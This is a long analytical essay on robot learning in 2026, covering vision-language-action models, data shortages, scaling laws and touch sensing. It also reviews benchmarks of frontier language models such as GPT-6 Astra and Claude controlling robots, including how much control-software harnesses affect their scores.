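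The AI companies describe a similar division of labour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. OpenAI staff still credit people with most of the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, although one pretraining specialist said an agent had suggested important ones, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Anthropic has said that Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, The Decoder reports. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to a summary by one of Anthropic's founders in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic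 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Incremental work can produce large gains. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders have typically overestimated how much computation was used. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), an outside estimate, put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year, twice the lower figure that Genewein and colleagues give. Over two years, the higher rate gives a 36-fold gain and the lower rate a ninefold one. Kaplan also calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to try out their ideas.

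Faster incremental progress could delay a shift or bring it forward. Companies have less reason to look for a new method while the current one keeps improving, but if the current method has a limit, they will reach it sooner.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki suggests that a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. He reasons from mathematics, where OpenAI's models rather suddenly began producing groundbreaking results once the base model's loss reached about 0.76. The comparison is imperfect because a computer can check a proof at once, whereas testing a training method takes chips and time. Naam is more sceptical, and estimates that the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

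Pachocki's threshold, however, limits how much a forecaster can learn from Epoch's test. Microsoft puts its MAI-2 base model's loss on OpenAI's data at 0.819, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's. The better of the two models in Epoch's test was therefore from before the jump in mathematics. A new test would be much better evidence if it used a GPT-6 model and a human method the model had not been exposed to.

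## How do today's robots learn, and what holds them back?

Whether robots must wait for a new AI method depends on where the current one still fails. The leading robot companies now each train one large network on a broad range of data, then adapt it to particular jobs, much as AI companies do with language models. Robots built this way fold towels for paying customers. But when researchers tested ten such models on a varied set of real tasks in July 2026, the best succeeded about one time in eight.

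### One cycle of a vision-language-action model

Suppose someone tells a two-armed robot to put a cup in the sink. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in that instruction, the latest pictures from the robot's cameras (typically one on the head and one on each wrist) and the current positions of its joints. The network divides each picture into small patches and converts each patch and word into a list of numbers. A transformer then relates these lists to one another. Developers usually pretrain this part on pictures and text from the internet, so it already links the word "cup" to the patches that show the cup.

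From this the model computes a short sequence of movements, such as 50 successive positions for every joint, covering one second. The motors carry out the sequence, or the first part of it, then the cameras take new pictures and the cycle starts again.

Developers train the network mainly by imitation. A person controls the robot remotely (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera pictures and the arms' movements, and training adjusts the weights until the network's movements resemble the person's. Most of these recordings show the task going well, so if the robot's hand drifts a centimetre off course, the cameras show a scene that few demonstrations covered, and the next movement is likely to be worse. Developers therefore add recordings of people correcting mistakes, or let the robot practise by reinforcement learning. They also combine data from different sources. For example,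 Physical Intelligence trained π0.5, the successor to π0, on data from several kinds of robot, including simpler single-armed ones, and on material that teaches what the objects in a kitchen are and where they belong.

The cycle has become much faster since RT-2 in 2023. RT-2 produced each movement as a string of numbers, one after another, as a language model produces words. It gave one to three commands a second, so a hand moving at 30 centimetres a second would travel at least ten centimetres between commands, which is too coarse for picking up a pen. π0, from 2024, starts with random numbers and refines them together into a whole second of movement. This takes 73 milliseconds, so the model could in principle react to new pictures about 13 times a second.

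### Learning a task from one example

The newest models differ from π0 mainly in needing less demonstration to learn a task. In August 2026 the start-up Generalist released GEN-1.5, which outputs 100 positions a second and keeps the last 30 seconds in memory. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that when someone places a recorded demonstration of three to 12 seconds in that memory, the robot attempts the same task immediately, with no further training. Across ten tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, it succeeded 59% of the time on average. After ten adjustments to its weights, based on five minutes of demonstrations per task, the average rose to 83%. Those adjustments changed the weights by less than 0.15%, which suggests that the model had already learned most of what the tasks required.

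Generalist compares GEN-1.5 to GPT-3, which made learning from a few examples famous in language models. The company says it never trained GEN-1.5 to learn this way, and that the ability appeared after more than eight months of pretraining on recordings of physical work. If so, scaling produced the ability without a change of paradigm. But the company chose the tasks, and they are short and simple. A robot with a 59% chance of success on each task would complete a job made up of five such tasks about 7% of the time if it could not recover from a failure. At 83% per task, it would complete the job 39% of the time.

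In the same month, Skild AI, another start-up, released S1, a model that copies a task from one video of a person doing it. *Skild AI launches S1* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that S1 succeeded on 66% of attempts at tasks it had never seen, some of which took ten minutes and dozens of steps. An equivalent model that received written instructions succeeded on only 9%. The gap suggests that robots may fail many new tasks because the description isn't clear enough, rather than because they can't make the movements. The result is hard to judge, since Skild released no paper and no model for others to test.

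Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, announced on 10 November, uses a reasoning model to interpret the instruction and plan the steps, and a VLA to turn each step into movement. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) reports that humanoid robots using the system on active production lines in Hungary and Germany took metal brackets out of bins and arranged them on trays in the order each car required, succeeding 96% of the time. At that rate, a robot that attempted one tray a minute would fail more than twice an hour.

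UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the remaining 4% to be difficult. Carolina Parada, who leads DeepMind's robotics work, added that developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in particular situations and a broad range of abilities. The model also runs on remote servers, which delays its responses. The alternative is to run a smaller model on the robot itself. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in July that its version could adapt to an entirely new robot body with a few hours of data.

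### Simulation, human video and world models

Teleoperation is a slow way to gather training data. One person controlling one robot for an hour produces at most an hour of recordings, so companies are trying several substitutes.

Simulation replaces the person's time with computation. Skild pretrains its models on simulations of many different robot bodies. For Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google used its language model Gemini 4 Argon to build a detailed virtual copy of a scene from camera recordings and generate thousands of practice attempts in it, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). Simulators now take much less work to prepare, and that work was one of their main drawbacks. The sim-to-real gap remains, because a camera can't record how slippery a bracket is. Generalist used no simulation in pretraining, but found that GEN-1.5, when shown a demonstration recorded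 in a simulator, could copy it with a real robot.

Videos of people are far more plentiful, and they show how real objects behave, but they don't show what a robot would have to do. A video of someone opening a jar doesn't record how hard the person gripped it, and a robot's hand may not be able to copy the grip anyway. Generalist partly solves this by recording people as they work with a pair of handheld grippers, whose movements a robot can repeat. According to NVIDIA, S1 takes a human video as its instruction and combines this with training on synthetic data.

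World models can learn from any video, including video without robots. Developers use these models in two ways. The humanoid maker 1X starts with a model that generates video and derives the robot's movements from it. Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC, from 2025, predicts the results of many possible movements in a simplified form, then picks the movement whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. This is roughly the design LeCun recommends. V-JEPA 2-AC needed only about 62 hours of robot recordings on top of its video training, but took around 16 seconds to choose each movement.

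Most companies combine at least two of these routes, and all of the routes still rely on a large pretrained network. Of these routes, world models would come closest to a paradigm shift if they became the dominant approach.

### Which tasks can robots do?

Company demonstrations are a poor guide to the state of the field because companies choose what to film. *Where Autonomy Works*, a February report by Rivière and Denain (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, is the most careful attempt to look beyond these demonstrations. They picked 14 tasks, looked for the best robot at each one, and checked how reliable and fast it was and whether it coped with new objects and places. They gave each task one of five grades.

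| Grade | What it means | Tasks in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown separate skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
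| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in a few real places | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially, with proven value | Picking varied items in a warehouse; underwater inspection |

Of the 14 tasks, 11 involve handling objects and three involve navigation. All three navigation tasks had moved beyond the laboratory, but warehouse picking was the only handling task that had. Rivière and Denain attribute the difference mainly to navigation's greater tolerance for small errors.

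Robots typically took three to ten times as long as people. Rivière and Denain don't regard this as the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. That argument holds only at the fast end of the range. In 20 hours, a robot working at a third of human speed does nearly seven hours of human work, but at a tenth it does only two. Speed matters less in a home, where few people mind if the laundry takes all afternoon.

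They say the main bottleneck is generalisation, which they call transfer. For instance, Physical Intelligence showed a robot unlocking a door with a key, but the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, so it had probably learned that one lock. A robot that can open only one lock is of little use. Lack of generalisation matters less in a warehouse, where the owner can arrange everything to suit the machine. The start-up Dyna Robotics has taken advantage of this in laundries, where its robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed inspection. However, a household's clothes vary more than towels do.

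There were exceptions even in February. Another Physical Intelligence model folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. π0.5, trained on data from about 104 homes, could tidy bedrooms in new homes, though it often failed on the first try.

Some of the assessment is already out of date. Rivière and Denain found no robot that could close a trash bag. By July, Gemini Robotics 2 could tie one in 44% of attempts, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Google reports that version 2.5 raised success rates by 30% to 100%, depending on the task. If bag-tying improved by a similar amount, its success rate would be between 57% and 88%. Rivière and Denain also found no robot that could clean a whole kitchen, but a robot controlled by GPT-6 Astra has since cleaned an unfamiliar kitchen. Neither result is reliable enough to move its task up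 a grade.

Two other changes are more important. The work at Mercedes-Benz would count as a pilot deployment, so warehouse picking is no longer the only kind of handling that robots have done outside the laboratory. The results from GEN-1.5 and S1 are also some evidence that robots can generalise to new tasks, which companies had rarely demonstrated in February. Generalisation is still the bottleneck, since success rates of 59% and 66% are far too low for paid work, but it looks more like a problem of degree than it did then.

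### How robot models do on a common test

All these results come from different tasks, so they cannot be compared. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a single test for all policies, made up of 42 tasks in simulation and 18 on real robots. The simulated part compared thirty policies trained on the same data, which included 100 demonstrations for each of 34 tasks. The other eight tasks, called "open", had no demonstrations and required the policy to use familiar skills for a new purpose. For comparison, three expert operators did the same tasks by remote control in virtual reality.

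| Ability tested in simulation | Best policy's success rate | Human operators |
|---|---|---|
| Coping with changed scenes | 9.3% | 87.8% |
| Precision | 12.0% | 64.0% |
| Long tasks | 14.9% | 74.3% |
| Memory | 12.1% | 74.3% |
| Open tasks | 1.7% | 79.8% |
| Average, best single policy | 8.8% | 76.0% |

The open tasks are the closest to what a household would want, and the policies almost never succeeded at them. Changing the scene hurt performance nearly as much. For half of the attempts at the first group of tasks, Chen and colleagues varied the lighting and background and scattered up to 25 irrelevant objects on the table. The policy with the best overall average scored 22 points out of 100 in the ordinary scenes, with credit for partly finished tasks, but only 1.6 in the altered ones. A version of π0.5 with extra training in three-dimensional space fell less, from 21 points to seven.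 X-WAM, the best of the models that combine a policy with a world model, also lost less than most when the scene changed, but its average success rate was only 3.8%.

Ten policies advanced to tests on real robots. The researchers took much the same precautions as the Toyota team, using an image overlay to place the objects and three judges who didn't know which policy was running. π0.5 came first with a success rate of 12.8%, while human operators completed every task. It stacked bowls in six out of ten attempts but never plugged in a charger. Over 180 attempts in all, chance could have put its overall rate anywhere from about 8% to 18%, which is too little variation to explain the gap with the human operators.

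The comparison is harsh on the robots in some respects. The human operators had more than a thousand hours of practice and had helped to record the training data. A policy trained on 100 demonstrations per task also has less data than a company would normally give it. In April 2026 Generalist reported that GEN-1, the predecessor of GEN-1.5, succeeded 99% of the time on simple tasks after an hour of robot data for each. More importantly, the leaderboard doesn't include GEN-1.5, S1 or Gemini Robotics 2.5. RoboDojo is therefore good evidence that the robot models available to most researchers generalise badly, but weak evidence about the best ones. The companies could settle the matter quickly by submitting their models, since the organisers can test a model over the internet without receiving a copy.

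### How large is the data shortage?

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, has given the best-known estimate of how far robots lag behind language models. In *Good Old-Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000-Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), he compares robot recordings with the time a person would need to read a large language model's training text. If the text comes to 13 trillion words and the person reads 240 words a minute without stopping, reading it would take about 900 million hours, or just over 100,000 years.

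The estimate assumes that a robot learns about as much from an hour of movement as a language model learns from an hour of reading, but nobody knows whether this is true. A second of video contains far more raw information than the four words someone might read in that time, but much of it is repetitive, and a robot also has to learn things that writers take for granted, such as how a bag sags when lifted. The estimate also assumes that a robot model starts from nothing, whereas RT-2 and π0 started from networks already trained on internet data. The 100,000 years are for a single robot, and a fleet of 10,000 working around the clock would collect the same number of hours in ten years.

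Companies have begun to close the gap. Remix Reality (2026) reports that GEN-1 was trained on more than 500,000 hours of physical activity. That is about 57 years of continuous recording, or about 1/1,800 of Goldberg's total. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for some paying job, then collecting data while they work. Warehouse-picking robots and Waymo's cars already do this. Data collection starts slowly because a company can't collect data from customers until its robots are useful to them, but the supply then grows with sales.

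The small amount of computation used to train robot models also suggests that data is scarce. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the largest models for robotic manipulation used about 1% of the training computation of frontier models. This estimate includes the computation used to train any language or image model on which the robot model was based, so it overstates how much was used for the robot training itself. Several of the strongest robot models came from companies that also train frontier models, and these companies could have used a hundred times as much computation if they had thought it worthwhile. Epoch AI concludes that a lack of data probably held them back, perhaps along with the limits of robot hardware.

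The estimate has a wide margin of error. Epoch AI left out many robot models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, because it could not estimate their computation even roughly, and its survey stopped in mid-2025, before GEN-1.5's eight months of pretraining. But the estimate implies that if someone finds a good source of data, the chips to exploit it will already exist, and robots could improve much faster than they have so far. Deep learning advanced rapidly in much the same way once ImageNet supplied the data.

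### What more data would buy

How much robots would gain from extra data is a question about scaling laws. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, searched 327 papers for experiments in which researchers had trained the same robot model on different amounts of data. They found that the failure rate usually followed a power law, much like the one for a language model's loss:

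failure rate = (A/D)^α + E.

D is the number of demonstrations, A is a constant that differs between experiments, and E is the failure rate that no amount of data would remove. To halve the removable failures, developers must multiply the data by 2^(1/α), which is about 24 at the median α of 0.217. Halving them by enlarging the model takes about 56 times as many parameters.

The exponent was much larger for tasks that resembled the training data, averaging 0.389, which means that six times the data would halve the failures. For unfamiliar tasks it averaged 0.155, and halving the failures would take 87 times the data. More data of the usual kind therefore helps least with generalisation, which is also where robots are weakest. Variety in the data seems to matter more than volume. One experiment that Sartor and Thompson discuss tested this directly and found that adding new objects and places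 helped more than adding demonstrations with the old ones.

Reliability looks even more expensive. The median best result in their collection was a success rate of 70%. To go from there to 99%, developers would have to cut failures thirtyfold. With the median exponent, and supposing that E is zero, this would take

30^(1/0.217) ≈ 6 million

times as much data. No company will ever collect that much, so if the formula were the whole story, robots would stay unreliable until a new method arrived.

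The formula describes only what happens when developers add data and change nothing else. GEN-1 raised the average success rate on a set of simple tasks from 64% to 99%, a cut in failures of about the same size, but its makers improved the pretraining and added reinforcement learning as well as data. Better methods lower A or raise α, even when they don't amount to a new paradigm.

The exponents are also rough. Many of the experiments had only three data points, and researchers seldom publish tasks on which every model failed. Sartor and Thompson add that robots gain more from scaling than do language models, whose exponent for data is about 0.076. But the robot exponent measures failures at a task, while the language exponent measures errors in predicting the next word, and small changes in those errors have accompanied very large changes in what language models can do.

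### Do robots need a sense of touch?

More data may not help if it is the wrong kind. Rodney Brooks makes this case in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay from September 2025. He points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors and that people rely on them constantly. In one experiment he describes, a person who normally lit a match in seven seconds took about four times as long after researchers numbed their fingertips. Videos and most robot recordings contain no information about touch. There is also no established way to record and store it, as there was for speech and pictures long before deep learning. Brooks therefore expects companies that train humanoids on video to fail at dexterity, however much video they use.

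The best reply comes from Benjie Holson, a roboticist who used to agree with him. In 2025, Holson designed a set of household challenges for robots. He thought several of them would require a sense of force, such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter. Physical Intelligence completed both within months. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson recalls learning on a visit that the company's robots had no force sensors, and admits that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do.

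Vision can partly substitute for touch. A wrist camera shows a key tilting or stopping when it meets the edge of the lock, and an arm that lags behind its commanded position is evidently pushing against something. The human operators in RoboDojo probably felt little of what the simulated robots touched, yet they passed 64% of the precision tasks, while the best policy passed 12%. Much of that gap must therefore come from something other than touch. Brooks could fairly answer that the operators could interpret the images because they had spent their lives learning how objects feel. The test also favours vision, because researchers can only collect demonstrations of tasks that people can do by remote control.

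The replies to Brooks are weaker on reliability. Rivière and Denain report that the robot with the key took about five times as long as a person, and that Physical Intelligence's success rate on Holson's challenges averaged around 52%. Amazon's Vulcan, one of the few robots they found handling varied objects in commercial use, does have force sensors, and Amazon promotes it as its first robot with a sense of touch.

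Google's results for Gemini Robotics 2 can support either side. With a five-fingered hand, the robot succeeded in 92% of its attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of its attempts to screw one in. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* attributes the difference to control, because a bulb going in has to stay aligned while the hand turns it, which a person does largely by feel. But a two-fingered gripper managed precise insertion in 89.6% of attempts, which suggests that some of the difficulty lies in controlling so many fingers.

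Brooks's claim that robots cannot learn dexterity without touch data already looks too strong for short tasks with simple grippers. A weaker version, that robots won't become dependable at such work without touch data, remains plausible. If true, it would matter a good deal for timelines, because companies would have to develop durable fingertip sensors, fit them to robots that lack them and start recording almost from scratch. The hundreds of thousands of hours of data they have collected would lack the most useful part. The most direct test would be to train two copies of one policy, one with fingertip sensors and one without, and count how often each fails on a few hundred unfamiliar locks.

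## Does progress in general AI models carry over to robots?

Robotics companies could get around their shortage of data if general-purpose models, which learn mostly from text and pictures, proved good at physical tasks. Amelia Michael, a research fellow at the Center for Technology & Statecraft, considered this possibility in an August 2026 essay, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

Michael saw only a weak link between robotics and frontier models at the time. Robot models contain only small language models, with three billion parameters in π0 and seven billion in Helix, a robot model from the humanoid maker Figure. Once such a language model can understand an instruction and find a cup on a table, a more capable one adds little, because the hard part is picking the cup up. New frontier models therefore had little effect on robots.

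She thought this might change once frontier models passed some threshold of ability. These models might control robots themselves, probably leaving moment-to-moment movement to a specialised policy at first. Or they might help researchers train much better robot models, by building simulators that model friction accurately, by working out from ordinary video how a robot would have to move, or by inventing new training methods. None of this would necessarily require much new robot data, so a forecaster who extrapolates the robot scaling laws, which imply a need for millions of times more demonstrations, could be far too pessimistic.

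Michael also gave reasons for doubt. Robots may need data that can only be collected by slow methods such as teleoperation, and coding agents had not dramatically sped up robotics. Ordinary robot models might also become good enough before frontier models make any difference.

### Ways to connect a language model to a robot

SayCan, the Google system from 2022, used a language model only as a planner. The robot had a fixed list of skills, and the system scored each one by multiplying two probabilities:

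score = P(the skill helps with the request) × P(the skill succeeds from here).

The language model estimated how helpful each skill would be, and a network trained on robots' attempts estimated its chance of success. Suppose someone reports a spill. Picking up a sponge may look most helpful, at 0.6, but if no sponge is in view, its chance of success might be 0.05, which gives a score of 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. Finding a sponge might score 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the robot looks for one. The language model brings general knowledge to the choice, for example that a placemat makes a poor rag, as Understanding Robots notes. But the robot can perform only the skills on its list.

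A language model can also write a program that controls the robot. The program runs at full speed without waiting for the model, but it handles only the situations the model wrote it to handle. Researchers from Nvidia and three American universities tested twelve frontier models this way in a framework called CaP-X. The Decoder reports that no model, given a single attempt, wrote programs as reliable as those written by people, and that even the best models failed without human-designed building blocks.

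In another arrangement, the language model supervises a specialised policy. The policy proposes each movement, and the language model accepts it, changes it or replaces it with its own.

Under direct control, the model commands the robot without a specialised policy. With an arm, the model usually takes in camera images and specifies a position for the gripper, and ordinary geometry software calculates the joint angles. The arm stays still while the model computes its next move, which does no harm if nothing else in the scene is moving, but a legged robot would fall over. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that balancing one would take about 83 commands a second, while language models manage one every 2.5 to 5 seconds even without extended reasoning, so they would have to be 200 to 400 times faster.

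### From 5.5% to 95%

In August 2025 Anthropic's best model, Claude Opus 4.1, could not operate a robot dog by itself. Ilie, Freeman and Troy recall that it got stuck trying to connect to the robot.

By July 2026, when Berman and colleagues published tests of twelve models, direct control was barely possible. On LIBERO, a set of simulated kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 11 of 200 attempts (5.5%). A specialised VLA called MolmoAct succeeded in 86%, according to Understanding Robots. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor, even though the researchers paused the simulation while the models worked out each command.

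The models seemed to struggle most with locating objects. Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32% when the researchers gave it a cursor it could move over the gripper camera's image to check what was at each point and how far away it was. On a real robot dog, Claude Opus 4.6 once mistakenly placed a small bin left of the centre of its view and concluded that it was out of the way. The bin was straight ahead, and the dog dragged it for a couple of metres.

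The models did better supervising a specialised policy, MolmoAct, than controlling the robot directly, but MolmoAct did better alone than with any of them supervising it. Mythos Preview interfered too often with movements that would have succeeded. However, on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone, Mythos Preview completed a significant share as its supervisor.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The company's *GPT-6 Astra* page describes it as a general model for computer use, science, coding and professional work. Robocurve, a start-up that tests AI models on real robots, soon tried it on the task of placing a block in a bowl. Astra succeeded in 95% of trials, whereas Claude Fable 5 had succeeded in 5%. Robocurve uses real robots because models that look strong in simulation can do much worse outside it, according to its profile at the investor Y Combinator.

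Robot tests often have few trials, but luck is a poor explanation for a difference this large even in a small test. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* describes an exact method for calculating the uncertainty in a success rate. By this method, if each model had only 20 trials, one success would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 25%, and 19 successes with a true rate as low as about 75%. However, the task with a block and a bowl is easy, so the result is weak evidence about performance on other tasks.

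Results on LIBERO support the same conclusion. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) tested six frontier models on ten LIBERO tasks, with the model commanding the gripper directly. Success ranged from 0% to 44%, depending on the model and how much it reasoned, and Astra did best, according to the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026). The set-up differed from Anthropic's, so the rise from 5.5% to 44% is only a rough measure of progress. Among the other models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was consistently good at putting things in baskets, and Claude Opus 5.5 improved substantially when it reasoned more.

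### How Astra came top of RoboDojo

The most detailed comparison with specialised models is *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which ran Astra 50 times on each of the 42 simulated tasks in RoboDojo. At every turn, Astra received three camera pictures and the positions of the arms, and replied with a target for one or both grippers. It completed 22.5% of its attempts, compared with 19.3% for a VLA called DM0.5, the best of the 40 specialised models on the public leaderboard. DM0.5's score was about twice the best average in RoboDojo's original comparison.

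| Group of tasks | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coping with changed scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Open tasks | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra's lead depends on the open tasks. DM0.5 was ahead in three of the five groups, and without the open tasks it would have averaged 23.7% to Astra's 20.4%. Understanding Robots concluded that a couple more tasks of the kind Astra was bad at might have put another model on top. RoboDojo has since given language-model agents a separate leaderboard.

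The differences on single tasks are larger. Astra arranged number tiles to form the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while no specialised model exceeded 5%. Astra never inserted tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did in 59% of attempts. In a mahjong task, Astra could choose the tile that matched the opponent's play but never completed the task, which one specialised model did in 90% of attempts. The language models received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, and the researchers did not rerun the specialised models with that text.

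Benchmark design can explain the ranking, but not Astra's large improvement over earlier language models. GPT-5.5 took the same test with the same software and descriptions, and completed 0.9% of its attempts.

### How much of the jump was control software?

A language model controls a robot through other software, often called a harness, which determines what information the model receives, when that information is updated and which commands the model can give. In Robocurve's tests, changing only the harness raised Astra's score from 66% to 97%.

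One of Robocurve's experiments shows how such a gain can happen. Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. Under the original controls, it sent a command, waited for the arm to finish and then computed the next one. Robocurve added tools, developed with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, that let the model adjust the arm's speed and send several commands at once. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that successes rose from five in ten to ten in ten with the same limit on calls to the model. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four, and the average AI cost per attempt fell from $164.34 to $12.72. Ten trials with each set of controls is a small sample, but if the new controls made no difference, a gap this large in the number of successes would occur only about 3% of the time.

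In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied the same effect on RoboDojo. They suspected that much of Astra's reported weakness came from the harness, so they changed it piece by piece and tested each version on the same 111 attempts, covering all 42 tasks. The score in the table gives credit for partly finished tasks.

| Change, added to those above it | Score out of 100 | Fully successful | Minimum AI cost per attempt |
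|---|---|---|---|
| Official harness | 29.7 | 22.5% | Not given |
| Keep every picture from the attempt | 34.7 | 27.1% | $3.76 |
| Stop each motion after 0.8 seconds | 38.0 | 31.0% | $4.94 |
| Report the grippers' own readings | 39.8 | 33.3% | $5.51 |
| Add estimated distances | 42.4 | 35.4% | $7.74 |
| Let the model calculate positions with code | 50.3 | 43.3% | $12.53 |

(The success rate in the first row comes from the full test of 2,100 attempts.)

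The official harness kept only the two most recent sets of pictures, so Astra couldn't look back at an object that the arm had since hidden. The harness's planning software also occasionally produced a wild swing, which the arm then completed. Stopping every motion early gave the model a chance to correct course. Images showing estimated distances helped it judge where objects were, and grasps at empty space fell from 41 to 16 over 42 attempts. In the last step, Wang and colleagues also removed the limit of 100 decisions per attempt, so the final rise can't be attributed to the code alone.

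Demonstrations, a library of skills that the system wrote for itself, and more reasoning effort gave no clear benefit. The changes that helped mostly gave the model better information about where things were, as Anthropic's cursor had in July.

These results weaken any comparison between the scores of models tested under different harnesses. They also mean that a poor score may reflect the harness more than the model. Astra scored 12.7 on RoboDojo's precision tasks with the official harness and 29.1 with the final one, slightly above DM0.5's 24.8 in the full test. The September results alone were not enough to conclude that language models can't do precise work.

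But the harness accounts for less of the jump than the model does. On RoboDojo, replacing GPT-5.5 with Astra in the official harness raised the success rate about 25-fold, while improving the harness roughly doubled Astra's rate. The official harness may have happened to suit Astra and not GPT-5.5. There is almost certainly a jump between models, but its size will stay uncertain until someone runs GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5 in the improved harness.

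### Hands, long jobs and the price of an attempt

In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave language models control of a simulated Unitree humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. A separate controller kept the robot balanced, which every model failed to do in Anthropic's tests.

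Laurente-Ticong reports that the best of nine models, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 trials and scored 71 with partial credit, compared with 46 for the original Astra. It did best on tasks that required little grasping. All nine models received full scores for walking around packages in a warehouse, and GPT-6.2 Astra also excelled at tasks with a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor. If it succeeded in all 40 trials of those four tasks, it succeeded in only 21 of the 60 trials of the other six. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the nine models placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, it had pressed the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers.

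Jobs with many steps are also still difficult. NVIDIA and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT built a benchmark called LADDER to measure how success falls as a job gets longer. The best general models complete jobs of eight to ten actions about a third of the time, according to Fakti.bg's *Technology giant NVIDIA and Bulgarian INSAIT have created a new platform*. If the steps were independent, each would succeed 87% to 90% of the time, far below the 99.95% that a dependable 20-step job requires. The general models still did better than a leading specialised model, which could move one object but almost never completed five or more actions.

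Robots' Last Exam, a harder test that appeared on 28 November, consists of whole jobs set in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses and laboratories, such as preparing a drink from start to finish. When the models controlled free-floating grippers, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of the 16 jobs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed one. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that none of the nine models completed any when they had to use the body of a two-armed robot, with its limited reach. So part of the difficulty is moving a robot's body, in addition to knowing what to do. On separate short tasks with the scene already prepared, Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80. These results are stronger evidence than the one kitchen that Stanford's researchers had Astra clean, because a single success doesn't give a success rate.

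General models are also much slower than specialised robot models. In Berman and colleagues' tests, a turn with one or two pictures usually took five to 15 seconds without reasoning. With a high reasoning setting, it took 15 to 60 seconds and sometimes up to three minutes, while π0 needs 73 milliseconds. In August, Claude Opus 5 could put a block in a bowl after removing a sheet of paper that covered it, but it took seven minutes, compared with about seven seconds for a specialised model.

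The cost is falling but is still too high for ordinary work. At the final settings in *JustRUA*, an attempt costs at least $12.53 and fewer than half succeed, so each success costs about $29. Some models on LADDER cost more than $6 per success. Robocurve's improved bottle task costs $12.72 for about four minutes, or roughly $190 an hour, excluding the robot. A warehouse could hire several people for that. However, Robocurve had just cut the cost to a thirteenth without changing the model, so the current price is a poor guide to what the same work will cost in a year.

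### A paradigm shift, a better planner or a flattering test?

Four days after Astra's release, MIT professor Phillip Isola made the best case for a radical change in *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026), which compares a language model operating a robot to an agent operating a computer. Today's robot intelligence mostly runs on the robot, and engineers customise it for each type of machine. A model in the cloud could control any robot with an internet connection, whether a car or a factory arm, with no new sensors or chips. Any improvement to the model would reach all of these robots at once. Isola concedes that robots controlled this way still perform far worse than dedicated systems, and adds that hackers might exploit the connection. His argument is about how quickly intelligence could spread between robots, and doesn't require any one robot to become much more capable.

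If Isola is right, the wait between an AI advance and a convincing robot demonstration, one of the four waits, nearly disappears. Deep learning took four years to get from AlexNet to a convincing grasping robot, whereas robots were painting pictures and stacking blocks within weeks of Astra's release, without needing to be trained. The wait for reliability has not shortened in the same way, and Isola's approach lengthens it in some respects, because a robot that depends on the cloud stops working when it loses its connection.

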